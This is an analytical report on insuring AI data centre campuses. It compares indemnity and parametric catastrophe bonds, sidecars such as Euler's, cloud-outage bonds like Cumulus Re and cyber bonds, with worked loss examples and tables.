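People who model these losses disagree most openly about business interruption. One modelling specialist told Insurance Insider ILS that interruption losses would be limited because data centres have good backup arrangements. Adil Imani, director of insurance-linked securities at Verisk, thought these losses could "compound really quickly" and exceed the damage to the building and its contents.

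Each could be right about a different kind of event. If a tornado levelled the whole example campus, the property loss would be $3.5 billion, while two years without income would cost only $1 billion. But a small fire might destroy $20 million of switchgear, the equipment that controls the electricity supply to one hall. Allianz Commercial reports waiting times of up to 80 weeks for new switchgear. The hall earns $125 million a year, so closing it for 80 weeks would cost $192 million, almost ten times the damage. A spare set on site might reduce that to a few weeks' income.

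The claims data tend to support Imani's view. In Allianz Commercial's analysis, business interruption claims are the most expensive of any line of insurance. *When the Cloud Goes Dark* (Claims Journal, 2026), an article by claims specialists, notes that the original damage may be only a small part of the total loss. It cites Delta Air Lines, which grounded about 2,000 flights over three days in August 2016 after electrical equipment failed. But Delta depended on its computers, whereas the owner of a leased AI campus might lose only rent.

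Backup systems help in short power cuts, but they do not always work. Power problems cause 45% of data centre outages, according to an Uptime Institute survey that Swiss Re cites. Backups may also be designed for hours or days of disruption, but repairing a major component takes most of a year.

A storm can shut a data centre without damaging it, for example by wrecking a substation several miles away. The site might then have no grid power until engineers replace the transformer, which can take up to 50 weeks to arrive. Upstream failures like this could account for a large share of losses. In a climate risk model that Allianz Commercial cites, business interruption makes up almost a third of projected losses at data centres, and more than 90% of it comes from disruption to suppliers rather than direct damage.

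Much of that cost might never reach an insurer, let alone a bond, because business interruption policies often exclude outages without physical damage. Owners can buy cover for damage at a supplier's site, but Wilde (2026) warns in *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims' Difficulty* that this cover often has strict conditions or a low separate limit (a sublimit). According to Lockton's *Stabilized Assets*, a broker's guide for property owners, insurers typically cover loss of power only after 40 to 60 days.

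The example campus loses about $1.37 million in income for each day without power. The table shows a case where the storm damage to the substation meets the policy's conditions and cover starts after 60 days.

| Time without power | Owner's lost income | Insured loss | Insured loss with a $100 million sublimit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $41 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| 50 weeks | $479 million | $397 million | $100 million |

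For the longer outage, the insured loss could be $397 million, $100 million or, if the policy required damage on the campus itself, nothing. A modeller who knew exactly when the power would return but hadn't read the policy could still be wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars. The sublimit makes the insured loss easier to estimate by capping it, but it leaves most of the loss with the owner.

Even the length of a claim can be disputed. Cover normally lasts until the damaged property is working again, but Wilde notes that customers may have moved their work elsewhere by then and may not come back. A policy could therefore stop paying while the owner is still losing income. Penalties owed to tenants add to the cost. An owner with one tenant on a long lease can estimate losses more easily because the lease sets the rent, although Lockton notes that an outage may give the tenant the right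 to end the lease.

A bond that covered only physical damage would avoid nearly all these problems. That may be why the plans reported in April put business interruption in separate vehicles. Cyberattacks, which can also stop a site without visible damage, raise separate modelling problems.

### Several policies on one campus

A model of a reinsurer's portfolio also has to add up losses correctly when the buildings, chips and power plant on one campus have separate insurance programmes. Suppose a reinsurer covers 10% of the losses under each, and a tornado does $400 million of damage to the buildings, $800 million to the chips and $300 million to the power plant. The reinsurer owes $40 million, $80 million and $30 million, or $150 million in total. If its records didn't show that the three policies covered the same campus, it might think its largest loss from one event was $80 million.

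The error in the probabilities can be much larger. If each policy had a 0.1% yearly chance of a full claim and the three were independent, all three would have full claims in the same year once in a billion years. If the same tornado caused all three claims, that would happen once in a thousand years. Good catastrophe models avoid this mistake by applying each simulated storm to every insured property in its path, but this works only if the records place the three policies at the same address.

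Even more policies can be involved. Allianz Commercial lists property, construction, business interruption, liability, cyber and financial policies that might all pay out after one event on a large campus. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the broker Howden also found that natural catastrophe, war and liability risks cluster in ways that individual insurance programmes do not capture.

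Two data centre campuses 15 miles apart might depend on the same substation, and a storm that destroyed it would interrupt both. One person involved in the fund managers' talks told Insurance Insider ILS that investors care about losses across "all the connected facilities" as well as at the data centre itself. To model these losses, a firm needs the sites' addresses and a map of their power supply.

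Wilde adds that the insurers in different layers may use different policy wordings and, after a disaster, disagree about what they owe. Investors in an indemnity bond would then have to wait for the outcome of a dispute that no storm model could have predicted.

### How far better data can help

Verisk has tried to fill some of these gaps with a database of more than 2,500 US data centres, described in Artemis' *Verisk launches U.S. Data Center Exposure Database*. The database gives each building's rooftop-level location, outline, construction type, floor area and capacity. It also records redundancy, meaning how much spare equipment a site has in case something fails. Users can load the data into Verisk's catastrophe models.

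This is a large improvement on county totals. With the outlines of the halls, a modeller can run simulated tornadoes across a campus and count how many buildings each one hits, instead of treating the whole site as one target. An insurer can also see which of its policies cover buildings on the same campus, and the redundancy data should help to separate sites that could keep running through a power failure from those that could not. Jay Guin, Verisk's chief research officer, said that insurers cannot measure an exposure they have not identified. Insurers do need more data, though Verisk also gains if they believe this, because it sells modelling tools.

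Even with a database of buildings, experience of how they fare in disasters will take a long time to build up. If insurers tracked 100 campuses as large as Abilene for ten years, they could expect about one strike by a tornado with EF2 winds, which is far too few to test a vulnerability curve. Modellers will have to rely on wind tests, inspections and damage to similar buildings, such as warehouses with the same kind of roof. They can at least show how much the roof assumption matters by publishing the expected loss under several versions of it. Sensors on the site could later measure precisely the wind or shaking that caused a loss.

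The features Artemis lists also do not include the age and value of the chips, the insurance terms or the substation that feeds each site. A modeller would have to get those from the owner and its insurers, and ask again whenever the owner replaced the chips.

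## Which trigger and which kind of vehicle would work?

The design of a deal determines how much uncertainty about damage investors bear. With a parametric bond, they need to know only how often a storm or earthquake of a given strength will strike the site. With an indemnity bond, their losses also depend on the strength of the roofs, the value of the chips and the wording of the policies. In a sidecar, they share all these risks with an insurer from the first dollar of its claims.

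### Why the first bond may be parametric

People involved in the early talks told Insurance Insider ILS in March that the first data centre cat bond could appear within two years and would probably have a parametric trigger. Adil Imani of Verisk thought such a trigger would be a good start because it would let fund managers "build confidence in the modelled loss outputs", including those for a data centre's contents.

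A trigger based on wind speed is attractive because the bond's expected loss would not depend on the state of the roofs or the price of the chips. For the $4 billion example campus, the $500 million bond with an indemnity trigger had an expected loss from tornadoes of 0.06% a year if the roofs held and 0.20% if rain got in. If the bond instead paid in full whenever tornado winds of at least 111 mph touched the site, the expected loss would be about 0.1% a year in either case. But the sponsor would have to judge how well a fixed payment matched its own losses.

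That judgement can go badly wrong. Jamaica had a $150 million parametric bond, arranged through the World Bank, when Hurricane Beryl struck in 2024. The actuary Xuan You writes in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* that the bond paid nothing despite heavy damage, because the storm's air pressure did not meet the trigger. Hurricane Melissa, the most powerful storm ever to make landfall in Jamaica, followed in October 2025. The bond then paid in full, and the government had the money by December.

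One fund manager suggested to Insurance Insider ILS that a data centre bond could reduce basis risk by using the site's own sensors instead of US government instruments, which may be many miles away. On-site sensors could measure ground acceleration in an earthquake or follow a tornado's track across the campus. An earthquake shakes a whole region, so a distant reading is still a rough guide to the shaking on site. But tornadoes are so narrow that one could destroy a hall without registering at a weather station a mile away.

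The next table compares three versions of the $500 million bond. The indemnity version covers losses between $1 billion and $1.5 billion. The site-wide parametric version pays the full $500 million if winds of at least 111 mph reach any part of the campus. The hall-by-hall version pays $250 million for each hall where sensors record such winds, up to $500 million.

| Tornado | Total loss | Indemnity | Parametric, site-wide | Parametric, hall by hall |
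|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 mph winds cross open ground and miss the halls | $50 million | Nothing | $500 million | Nothing |
| 120 mph winds wreck one hall, and weaker winds damage a second | $1.2 billion | $200 million | $500 million | $250 million |
| 105 mph winds open the roofs of two halls, and rain ruins the chips | $1.2 billion | $200 million | Nothing | Nothing |

When the tornado misses the halls, the site-wide bond costs investors their whole $500 million for $50 million of damage. Sensors at the halls prevent this and bring the payout for the wrecked hall much closer to what an indemnity bond would pay. They do not help with the 105 mph tornado, because even an exact wind reading does not show whether a roof has let in the rain. That tornado causes just as large a loss but leaves the sponsor without the $200 million it needed.

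The designers could lower the threshold to 100 mph, but the bond would then pay out in more storms that did little harm, and investors would want a higher premium. They could also add a rain or humidity sensor inside each hall. This would bring the trigger closer to measuring damage, so modellers would again need to know how well the roofs resist wind.

The campus owner could gain from a high reading, so investors would probably want an independent firm to run the sensors. The contract would also need a rule for what happens if the tornado destroys a sensor. A new sensor has no past readings, so modellers would have to use regional records to estimate how often its readings would have reached the threshold. Xuan You recommends simulating many possible disasters to show a buyer where the payout might differ from the loss.

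Parametric bonds have made up only about 5% of issuance over the past ten years, according to Insurance Insider ILS, and they are most common for earthquakes. For other US disasters, investors have on average demanded higher returns on parametric bonds than on indemnity bonds with the same expected loss. Buyers of a tornado bond with on-site sensors would therefore have to assess both an unfamiliar type of property and an unfamiliar trigger.

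### What a lender gains from cover that may not match the loss

A lender's main worry after a disaster is whether the borrower can keep up its loan payments, so a payout can help the lender even if it is unrelated to the repair bill. Suppose the owner of the example campus has borrowed $2.5 billion and pays 7% interest, or $175 million a year. A hurricane leaves the halls undamaged but wrecks a substation several miles away, and the campus has no power for 50 weeks. A bond covering physical damage on the campus would pay nothing, and the owner's business interruption policy might not pay either. A parametric policy that paid $140 million because of the wind speed would cover more than nine months' interest.

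Descartes Underwriting, a parametric insurance specialist, already offers policies of this size, though they are insurance rather than bonds. It launched a range for data centres in January 2026, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Descartes targets data centre developers with $140m parametric solution* (2026). Artemis' *Parametric specialist Descartes unveils catastrophe product suite for data centres* reports that lenders, investors and operators can buy up to $140 million of cover per policy for US earthquakes and hurricanes. The range covers up to 20 perils, including tornadoes, floods, extreme heat and deep freezes, and can pay when a disaster delays construction without damaging the site.

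Descartes gives the example of a flood in Northern Virginia that forces a data centre to shut down its cooling and electrical systems. The physical damage is small, but the operator loses income and may owe penalties to several tenants. The policy would pay almost immediately, and the amount would depend on the depth of water measured on the site.

Fast payment is a large part of the value. Jamaica received its $150 million within about two months of Melissa, whereas an indemnity bond can take years to pay. An owner could use the money to meet loan instalments and order replacement switchgear while insurers settled the main claim.

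However, a lender could not safely accept such a policy in place of property insurance. After the 105 mph tornado, its borrower would have two ruined halls and no parametric payment. The $140 million limit is also small for a large site. It is 28% of the example campus's top layer and less than 1% of the value of a $20 billion campus. Descartes presents the cover as a way to top up limits and fill deductibles. Lenders that insist on insurance for the full cost of construction would probably see a parametric bond the same way.

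### What investors must accept in an indemnity bond

Richard Pennay of Aon Securities told Insurance Insider ILS that cat bonds could cover data centres on an indemnity basis if the deals were well structured and modelled. Investors are familiar with indemnity triggers, since most cat bonds already use them. But most of those bonds cover thousands of ordinary buildings, so a mistake about one building hardly matters, while a mistake about the chips in one hall of a data centre campus could determine whether investors lose anything.

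Investors would first have to accept a method for valuing the equipment, and then a way to handle changes in its value. The premium on a bond that the investment company Blackstone sponsored in 2023 can change when the risk in the covered property portfolio changes, according to Artemis' *Blackstone indemnity cat bond an ILS market milestone*. If new chips raised the modelled expected loss of a data centre bond by half, a similar clause could raise the premium by half. The owner would keep its cover, and investors would receive more for the added risk. Raising the attachment point instead would protect investors without a higher premium, but leave the owner with less cover just after it had bought expensive equipment.

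Investors would also have to trust the insurer that handles the claims. If the insurer has transferred the whole top layer to them, it has little financial reason to dispute the last few hundred million dollars of a claim. It could reassure investors by keeping part of the layer. If it kept 10%, it would pay $20 million of the tornado's $200 million loss in the top layer, and the bond would pay $180 million.

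In return, the sponsor gets a payout that matches its losses. The indemnity bond pays $200 million in both of the $1.2 billion storms, whether wind or rain did the damage. An insurer that has promised to pay the owner's losses needs this match more than a lender with a property policy already in place. The two triggers could also be combined. For example, a small parametric policy could provide cash in the first weeks, and an indemnity bond could pay for the largest losses once the claims were settled.

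### Euler's sidecar

Niklaus Hilti's plan at Euler ILS Partners avoids the choice of trigger because investors would take a fixed share of one insurer's data centre policies. Hilti told Insurance Insider ILS in March that the firm wanted to start with about $1 billion of catastrophe cover, which it could increase "relatively quickly". Under the plan Insurance Journal described in April, Euler would work with an insurer that writes specialist policies.

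Suppose an insurer collects $300 million a year from data centre policies, and a sidecar with $1 billion of collateral takes half of the premiums and claims. The sidecar receives $150 million of premium but pays the insurer a $30 million commission for finding, pricing and managing the business. Fires, leaks and other routine claims cost the insurer $60 million in an ordinary year, and the sidecar pays half. The insurer also has a 20% share of the $1.4 billion programme at the example campus. When the tornado causes a $1.2 billion loss there, the owner bears the first $100 million, the insurer owes $220 million and the sidecar pays $110 million of that. The last column shows a year in which a hurricane hits several campuses and costs the insurer $1.4 billion.

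| $ million | Ordinary year | Tornado at the example campus | Hurricane at several campuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the premiums | 150.0 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Commission to the insurer | −30.0 | −30.0 | −30.0 |
| Half of routine claims | −30.0 | −30.0 | −30.0 |
| Half of storm claims | 0 | −110.0 | −700.0 |
| Return on collateral at 3.66% | 36.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Investors' gain or loss | +126.6 | +16.6 | −573.4 |

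The tornado that costs the indemnity bond's investors $200 million leaves the sidecar's investors with a small profit. After commission and routine claims, $90 million of premium remains. This falls slightly short of their storm losses, but the return on the collateral more than covers the gap. The sidecar also covers electrical fires, which a natural disaster bond excludes. In exchange, its investors bear every problem of valuation and policy wording that affects the insurer's claims. They would rely heavily on the insurer's skill, though the insurer would lose as much as they did on each claim. Artemis' *Euler ILS Partners sees $1bn fund opportunity for data centre sidecar risk* describes this shared exposure as one purpose of the structure. If the sidecar covered only catastrophe losses, as Hilti's remark in March suggests, investors would avoid the routine claims but receive less premium.

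There was no public report by early December 2026 that the vehicle had launched, though a private vehicle could have started without an announcement. Evans (2026) reports in *Euler ILS Partners signs multi-year catastrophe risk analytics agreement with Moody's* that Euler was still building up its analysis in September, when it signed a multi-year agreement to use Moody's catastrophe models. Euler also runs other insurance investments, so the agreement does not prove that a data centre fund was close to launching.

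Hilti's precedent comes from offshore oil. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, demand for oil rig insurance exceeded what ordinary insurers could easily supply. Hilti's team, then at Credit Suisse, raised money from institutions for a vehicle that backed one insurer's policies on about 200 high-value rigs. Hilti told Bloomberg, in the story Insurance Journal republished, that the vehicle lasted two years and made money for its investors. When clients no longer need the extra cover, Hilti said, "we basically give investors their capital back and pull out."

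The precedent is good evidence that investors will back a few hundred very expensive and unusual assets if an insurer shares the risk, but weaker evidence that such assets are safe to insure. If each of the 200 rigs had a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster, there would still have been a two-in-three chance of no disasters in two years. The team also raised the money just after a disaster, when cover was scarce, whereas a data centre sidecar would have to attract investors before any comparable loss.

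The ability to pull out suits investors better than it suits lenders. Property sidecars usually last one to three years, and an insurer may find them harder to replace than ordinary reinsurance because fewer investors back them, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Assessing The Rise Of P/C Insurance Sidecars*. A developer with a ten-year loan would have to renew its insurance several times, and the insurer might offer it a lower limit if the sidecar had gone. Cat bonds have a similar drawback because their average term is three years.

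### One campus or many

Investors in the early talks preferred a portfolio of data centres insured by one company to a single site, according to Insurance Insider ILS. A portfolio lets the same collateral cover more sites. Suppose ten campuses, far apart, each have a 0.1% yearly chance of a tornado strong enough to cause a $500 million claim. Ten separate bonds would need $5 billion of collateral. One shared $500 million bond would be enough unless two or more campuses were hit in the same year, which would happen about once in 22,000 years.

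The shared bond would have an expected loss of about 1% a year, ten times that of a bond on one campus, but the owners or their insurers could split the premium. Investors would earn more on their capital, and the fixed costs of modelling and arranging the deal would be spread over ten sites. However, the first loss at any campus would use up the money, leaving the other nine without cover until the sponsor arranged more.

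This advantage shrinks when the sites are close together, as in the clusters that Swiss Re describes. If five of the ten were in the same stretch of coastal Texas, one hurricane could cause five claims of $500 million each, and the shared bond would cover only a fifth of the total. A sponsor could reduce this risk by choosing campuses in different regions or capping the share of the portfolio in any one region.

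A portfolio also does little about modelling errors that all the sites share. If a modeller wrongly assumes that a common roof design will keep out rain, the estimate will be wrong for every campus with that roof. Investors could ask for a mix of designs, but large developers often repeat one design because it is quicker to build.

A single-site bond is more useful to a lender that wants a named amount of cover for one campus. It is also simpler to describe, and sensors on one site are easier to check than sensors on 30. But investors' money would be at risk on one set of buildings and one estimate of the chips' value. They might accept this for a small bond that made up a tiny part of a fund. A $1 billion bond on one campus would concentrate much more risk in one place than the market is used to.

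### Who could sponsor the bond

Reinsurers are the best-placed sponsors because they already hold shares of the risk at many campuses, and Joe Peiser of Aon expects a reinsurer to sponsor the first bond. Reinsurers could also cope with a parametric trigger better than most sponsors. If the 105 mph tornado struck the example campus and the bond paid nothing, a reinsurer covering a tenth of the insured loss would owe $110 million, which a large reinsurer could absorb. Peiser's forecast is therefore compatible with the view that the first bond will be parametric.

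An insurer knows the sites better and could sponsor either a bond or a sidecar. But insurers pass on most of the cover for large infrastructure projects, so they have less risk left to place with investors. Zurich's new quota share, for instance, provides up to $1 billion for data centres under construction (Jain, 2026, *Zurich gets $1bn reinsurance protection for data centres*). In September, Zurich was also considering its first sidecar (Intelligent Insurer, 2026, *Zurich targets data centres with $1bn deal; mulls first sidecar*).

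Insurance Insider ILS lists banks that finance construction among the possible sponsors. If a bank's bond covered missed loan payments, investors would lose money even when a borrower failed for commercial reasons. A parametric trigger avoids this because the bond pays only if the disaster occurs. A bank with loans on 20 campuses could use one bond to protect its loan book, but each borrower would still need its own property insurance.

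Large companies outside insurance have already sponsored cat bonds for their own property. In December 2020 Google's parent company, Alphabet, obtained $237.5 million of cover against California earthquakes, according to Artemis' *Phoenician Re Ltd. (Series 2020-1)*. The bond had an indemnity trigger and covered losses between $1.5 billion and $1.75 billion at all of Alphabet's subsidiaries. It appears to have covered all kinds of property, so it probably included any data centres the company owned in California. Artemis reported that a second bond soon added $95 million. A third, in December 2021, provided $275.5 million, also with an indemnity trigger, according to Artemis' *Phoenician Re Ltd. (Series 2021-1)*.

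Alphabet reached investors through intermediaries. Its captive, Imi Assurance, insured the company and bought reinsurance from Hannover Re. Hannover Re then bought matching protection from Phoenician Re, the special-purpose company that sold the bonds. If an earthquake caused a large enough loss, the payout would pass back through the same companies to Alphabet.

Blackstone used a similar chain and later changed triggers. Its first bond, in 2021, provided $50 million against California earthquakes, with a parametric trigger based on readings for specific locations, according to Artemis' *Wrigley Re Ltd. (Series 2021-1)*. In 2023 it obtained $250 million of indemnity cover until 28 July 2026, according to Artemis' *Wrigley Re Ltd. (Series 2023-1)*. Of this, $150 million covered California earthquakes. The other $100 million covered named storms across the United States and Canada, as well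 as earthquakes in Canada and every US state except California. Artemis called it the first corporate bond to cover named storms on an indemnity basis. The warehouse owner Prologis sponsored its first earthquake bond in December 2021, according to the law firm Mayer Brown, and returned to the market in 2024.

People quoted by Insurance Insider ILS expect data centres to follow Blackstone's path from a small parametric bond to a larger indemnity one. But Alphabet used an indemnity trigger from the start, so a parametric first step is not essential. Both companies owned property at many locations and insured it mainly against disasters that modellers know well, so neither precedent shows that investors would accept tornado risk at a single campus.

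The intermediaries add cost, and Bermuda's rules are one reason for them. Special-purpose insurers there support about 85% of the world's ILS capacity, but they can sell only reinsurance, mostly to highly rated insurers and reinsurers, according to Xuan You. In January 2026 the Bermuda Monetary Authority proposed a new class of insurer for parametric cover in *New Parametric Special Purpose Insurance Class (PSPI)* (2026). These insurers could sell fully collateralised cover directly to large, sophisticated companies, according to Skadden's *Bermuda Proposes New Parametric Special Purpose Insurance Class* (2026). If the proposal takes effect, a data centre owner could buy parametric cover without a captive or a reinsurer, though an indemnity deal would still need them.

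The biggest technology companies could use Alphabet's approach to cover data centres in several regions, but they are the owners most able to bear a loss themselves. Alphabet's earthquake bonds show that even a very rich company may want outside cover for a rare, large loss. A developer with a single campus cannot offer investors a spread of sites and often has no captive insurer. It is more likely to benefit from a bond that its insurer or reinsurer sponsors, if that protection leads them to offer the campus a higher limit.

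## What existing bonds show about cyberattacks and outages

The plans reported in April 2026 kept cyberattacks and business interruption out of the proposed property bonds and put them in separate vehicles. One likely reason is that a faulty software update or malicious code can stop data centres on several continents at once, whereas a tornado damages only what lies in its path.

This weakens the case for pooling sites. Suppose ten widely separated campuses each have a 1% yearly chance of a long shutdown caused by a fault in their cooling-control software. If the faults were unrelated, two or more campuses would shut down in the same year only about once in 230 years. If all ten ran the same software and a single flaw stopped them together, they would all shut down once in a century on average, and a bond large enough for one claim would have to cover ten.

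Since 2023, insurers and reinsurers have sold bonds that cover them against cloud outages and cyberattacks. These bonds provide the closest evidence of how investors treat such risks at AI data centres.

### How the Cumulus Re bonds work

The German reinsurer Hannover Re sponsors the Cumulus Re bonds. It covers insurers whose cyber policies compensate businesses when computer systems fail. Many of those businesses rent computing from the same few cloud providers, so a long outage at one of them could bring claims from many of Hannover Re's clients at once.

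According to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026), the latest bond pays after sustained downtime at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud in specified US and EU regions. A region is a group of data centres that a provider runs in one area. The contract sorts the regions into three tiers by potential exposure, each with its own payout formula. Artemis' *Cumulus Re (Series 2026-1)* (2026) reports that an outage had to last more than 24 hours in the first two issues. The 2026 issue has a different waiting time, which Artemis did not know. The outage must also meet a severity threshold set for each covered service.

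Parametrix, a New York firm that monitors cloud services, designed the trigger and modelled the risk. It is also the calculation agent, so it determines whether an outage meets the terms. By 2025 it had data on more than 2,600 past outages and 260 billion readings of performance and availability, according to Araullo, in *Parametrix issues second cat bond to cover aggregated cloud-outage events*. That is far more data than anyone has on tornadoes at AI campuses, though few of those outages can have come close to stopping a region for a whole day. Investors rely heavily on Parametrix, which also has an interest in the growth of outage insurance. In August 2026 AIG launched a parametric cloud outage policy with Parametrix's help, according to Willard (2026), in *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*.

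The same trigger would be harder to use for a private AI campus, because only the operator and its tenant can see whether the chips are running, whereas any customer can test whether a public cloud service is working. The operator and tenant would have to give an independent firm access to their readings.

Hannover Re places the notes privately through Kaith Re, its Bermuda company. The notes pay no interest but sell at a discount. Investors paid 93% of face value, or $32.55 million, for the 2026 notes and will receive $35 million in April 2027 if no qualifying outage occurs. Artemis' *Parametrix delighted by investor support for Hannover Re* (2026) reports that the issues have grown from $13.75 million in 2024 to $20 million in 2025 and $35 million in 2026, and that the latest attracted the most investors.

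Even so, $35 million is 3.5% of the $1 billion bond under discussion for data centres and 0.35% of the $10 billion limits that some developers seek. At the example campus, it would replace less than 26 days' income. The notes also protect a reinsurer against cloud customers' claims, which differ from a data centre owner's losses. A software fault at AWS could stop thousands of websites without costing the building's landlord anything, because AWS would still owe the rent.

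### Whether an outage has triggered the notes

The best-documented test came on 20 October 2025, when AWS had problems for almost 15 hours. Parametrix's Sharon Haran said that services were completely unavailable for only about two and a half hours, after which recovery work greatly reduced the impact for more than half of the region's users, according to Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025). Haran would not comment then on the trigger for the Cumulus Re bond, but Parametrix stated in April 2026 that no event had triggered it in its first two years, which included the AWS outage.

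| Outage | Length | Estimated insured loss | Effect on Cumulus Re |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Almost 15 hours, about 2.5 of them fully down | $38 million to $581 million | Not triggered |
| Google Cloud in the UK, October 2026 | Several hours | No estimate found | No reported payout |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | About 38 hours, 18 of them severe | $100 million to $700 million | No reported payout |

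The AWS loss estimate comes from the modelling firm CyberCube, which counted about 70,000 affected organisations, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025). Some customers may have been without service for more than 12 hours, long enough to claim on an ordinary cyber policy. Hannover Re could therefore have owed some claims without receiving anything from the bond, because it had bought cover only for much longer outages.

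The Google outage disrupted financial firms and public sector websites (Rooprai, 2026, *Google Cloud Outage in UK Eases After Affecting Digital Banks*). It was probably too short to matter to investors, and it happened outside the US and the EU.

The Microsoft outage of 12–14 November lasted in total well beyond the 24 hours that the earlier notes required, although the severe part did not. It may not have counted anyway, because the bond covers specified cloud services and Microsoft 365 is a set of office and email programs. Insured losses were modest for such a long event. Howard (2026) reports in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* that CyberCube thought they would probably be below $100 million, because most customers were inconvenienced but could find workarounds. The length of an outage can therefore be a poor guide to the size of claims. The same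 would be true of a data centre bond with this type of trigger, since a one-day outage might ruin a contract with one tenant and hardly affect another.

### The wider market for cyber catastrophe bonds

Beazley, a specialist insurer, raised $45 million from the first cyber cat bond in January 2023. The bond would pay out if total claims from a cyberattack exceeded $300 million. Its buyers included Fermat, according to Insurance Insider. Beazley sold two more private tranches that year before moving to the 144A market, where more funds can buy. The table covers sales up to March 2026.

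| Sponsor | Amounts sold, $ million | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Beazley | 81.5 in private notes, then 140, 160, 210 and 300 | Its own losses from one event |
| Chubb | 150 and 150 | Its own losses, from one event in the first bond and over a year in the second |
| Axis | 75 | Its own losses from one event |
| Swiss Re | 50 | All insurers' losses from one event |
| Hannover Re | 13.75, 20 and 35 | Cloud downtime |

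Together, these bonds raised less than $1.4 billion in just over three years, not much more than insurers were discussing for a single data centre bond. The rating agency AM Best counted $1.235 billion of 144A cyber bonds outstanding at the end of 2025, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*, but $415 million of that was in two-year bonds sold in late 2023 that were about to mature.

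Sales vary widely from year to year because there are so few sponsors. They came to $470 million in 2025, of which Beazley and Chubb raised $450 million in the last quarter. So far in 2026, Cumulus Re has raised $35 million, in March. Evans (2026) reports in *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* that Beazley returned on 23 November with a target of at least $200 million. If that bond closes at its target and no other deal emerges, the 2026 total will be $235 million, half the 2025 figure and about 1% of all cat bond issuance.

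Beazley's $300 million bond, the largest so far, shows how the usual design works. According to Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025), one class of notes covers 60% of Beazley's losses between $500 million and $600 million, the next covers 25% of losses between $600 million and $1 billion, and the last covers 35% of losses between $1 billion and $1.4 billion. If a single attack cost Beazley $800 million, investors would lose all $60 million of the lowest class and half of the $100 million middle class, and Beazley would recover $110 million.

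There is no public record of a payout on any cyber cat bond. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. CyberCube estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion and thought it might be the largest single loss in cyber insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024). Most 144A cyber bonds start to pay only when one insurer's losses reach $500 million or more. Even if the industry had lost $1.5 billion, the insurer Beazley would have had to bear a third of it to reach that level. Euler ILS Partners also expected losses from the Microsoft 365 outage to fall well below the level at which cyber cat bonds start to pay, according to Willard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*.

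The lack of losses so far is weak evidence that the models are right. The modelled chance of any loss to the lowest class of Beazley's bond is 2.33% a year, which implies a more than 90% chance of three years without a loss. Three loss-free years would still be likely if the true risk were twice as high.

In July 2026 the investment manager Man Group argued that high attachment points and single-event terms should protect existing cyber bonds from the turbulence that AI models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could cause, according to Artemis' *Reinsurance linked investment* (2026). These terms protect investors from many small attacks, but give less protection against one very large attack. Chubb's second bond adds up losses over a year, so it lacks the single-event limit.

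### War and infrastructure exclusions

The policies behind these bonds exclude some of the worst events. Conventional cyber insurance does not cover attacks that a state directs or controls, and most policies exclude attacks on critical national infrastructure, according to *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024), a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance chief executives. Insurers define such infrastructure differently, and it may be impossible to prove quickly who was behind an attack.

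The cause of a shutdown could decide whether a data centre owner's cover pays. If criminals disabled the cooling at the example campus, a cyber policy might pay for the lost income. If a foreign government did the same thing, the insurer could refuse the claim. If the attack hit the power grid instead, the infrastructure exclusion might apply. A property bond for hurricanes and earthquakes would not pay in any of these cases, even though the halls would be idle.

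Physical attacks are another gap. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, links to a report of drones disrupting an AWS data centre in the Middle East, which supports Laurent Rousseau's warning that data centres could become targets in unstable times. But the year's other large outages came mainly from software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, to which war exclusions would not apply.

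A parametric trigger based on time offline can avoid some arguments about blame, because it does not depend on who caused the outage. The contract could still exclude war, and investors would probably want it to.

### What holds the market back

Pain interviewed people at about 25 organisations, including all five sponsors of the cyber bonds sold up to 2024 and investors who managed about 40% of the insurance-linked securities (ILS) market. Nearly all of them expected growth to be steady rather than sudden.

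Contract wording was a major deterrent for investors. Policies define cyber events differently, and before the CrowdStrike outage some investors had not realised that an accident could count as well as an attack. An attack may also come to light slowly, which makes it hard to say when one event ends and another begins. Cloud outages are simpler because the contract can specify how many hours an outage must last. A data centre bond limited to physical damage from named storms would avoid most of these problems, but one that also covered outages would face them.

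The early cyber bonds also attracted few buyers, perhaps 10 to 15 investors, whereas a natural catastrophe bond can attract 30 to 40. Some funds had no authority from their clients to take cyber risk, and getting it can require the approval of a pension fund's trustees. Funds that can buy only natural disaster risk could still buy a data centre storm bond but might have to refuse one that also covered cyberattacks, which is a practical argument for the separate vehicles reported in April. Other investors worried that a major cyber event would also pull down share prices.

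Price was the other obstacle. The early bonds paid investors an average of more than eight times the expected loss, about twice the multiple for unusual risks such as meteorites and volcanoes. Pain attributes part of this to a "novelty premium", the extra return investors want for something unfamiliar. That premium has since shrunk. AM Best found that multiples on Beazley's bonds fell from 10.5–11.3 in 2024 to 5.1–8.5 in the latest issue, still well above the 2025 average of 2.97 for property bonds.

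AM Best thinks the fall may be due more to sponsors' openness about their portfolios and models than to the novelty wearing off. Beazley let investors compare results from two modelling firms, both of which had its detailed underwriting data. A data centre sponsor could do the same. Beazley's progress from $45 million to $300 million in under three years suggests that a small private deal can be a useful start, even if it covers very little of what the sponsor needs.

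Demand for data centre cover differs from demand for cyber cover. AM Best expects only modest growth in cyber bonds because ordinary insurers and reinsurers have plenty of capacity and customers are not buying much more cover. Lenders to the largest data centres, however, want more cover than the market usually provides. Cyber sponsors have also been able to build up their bonds slowly, but a developer trying to close a loan on a $20 billion campus could not wait three years for investors to become comfortable with the risk.

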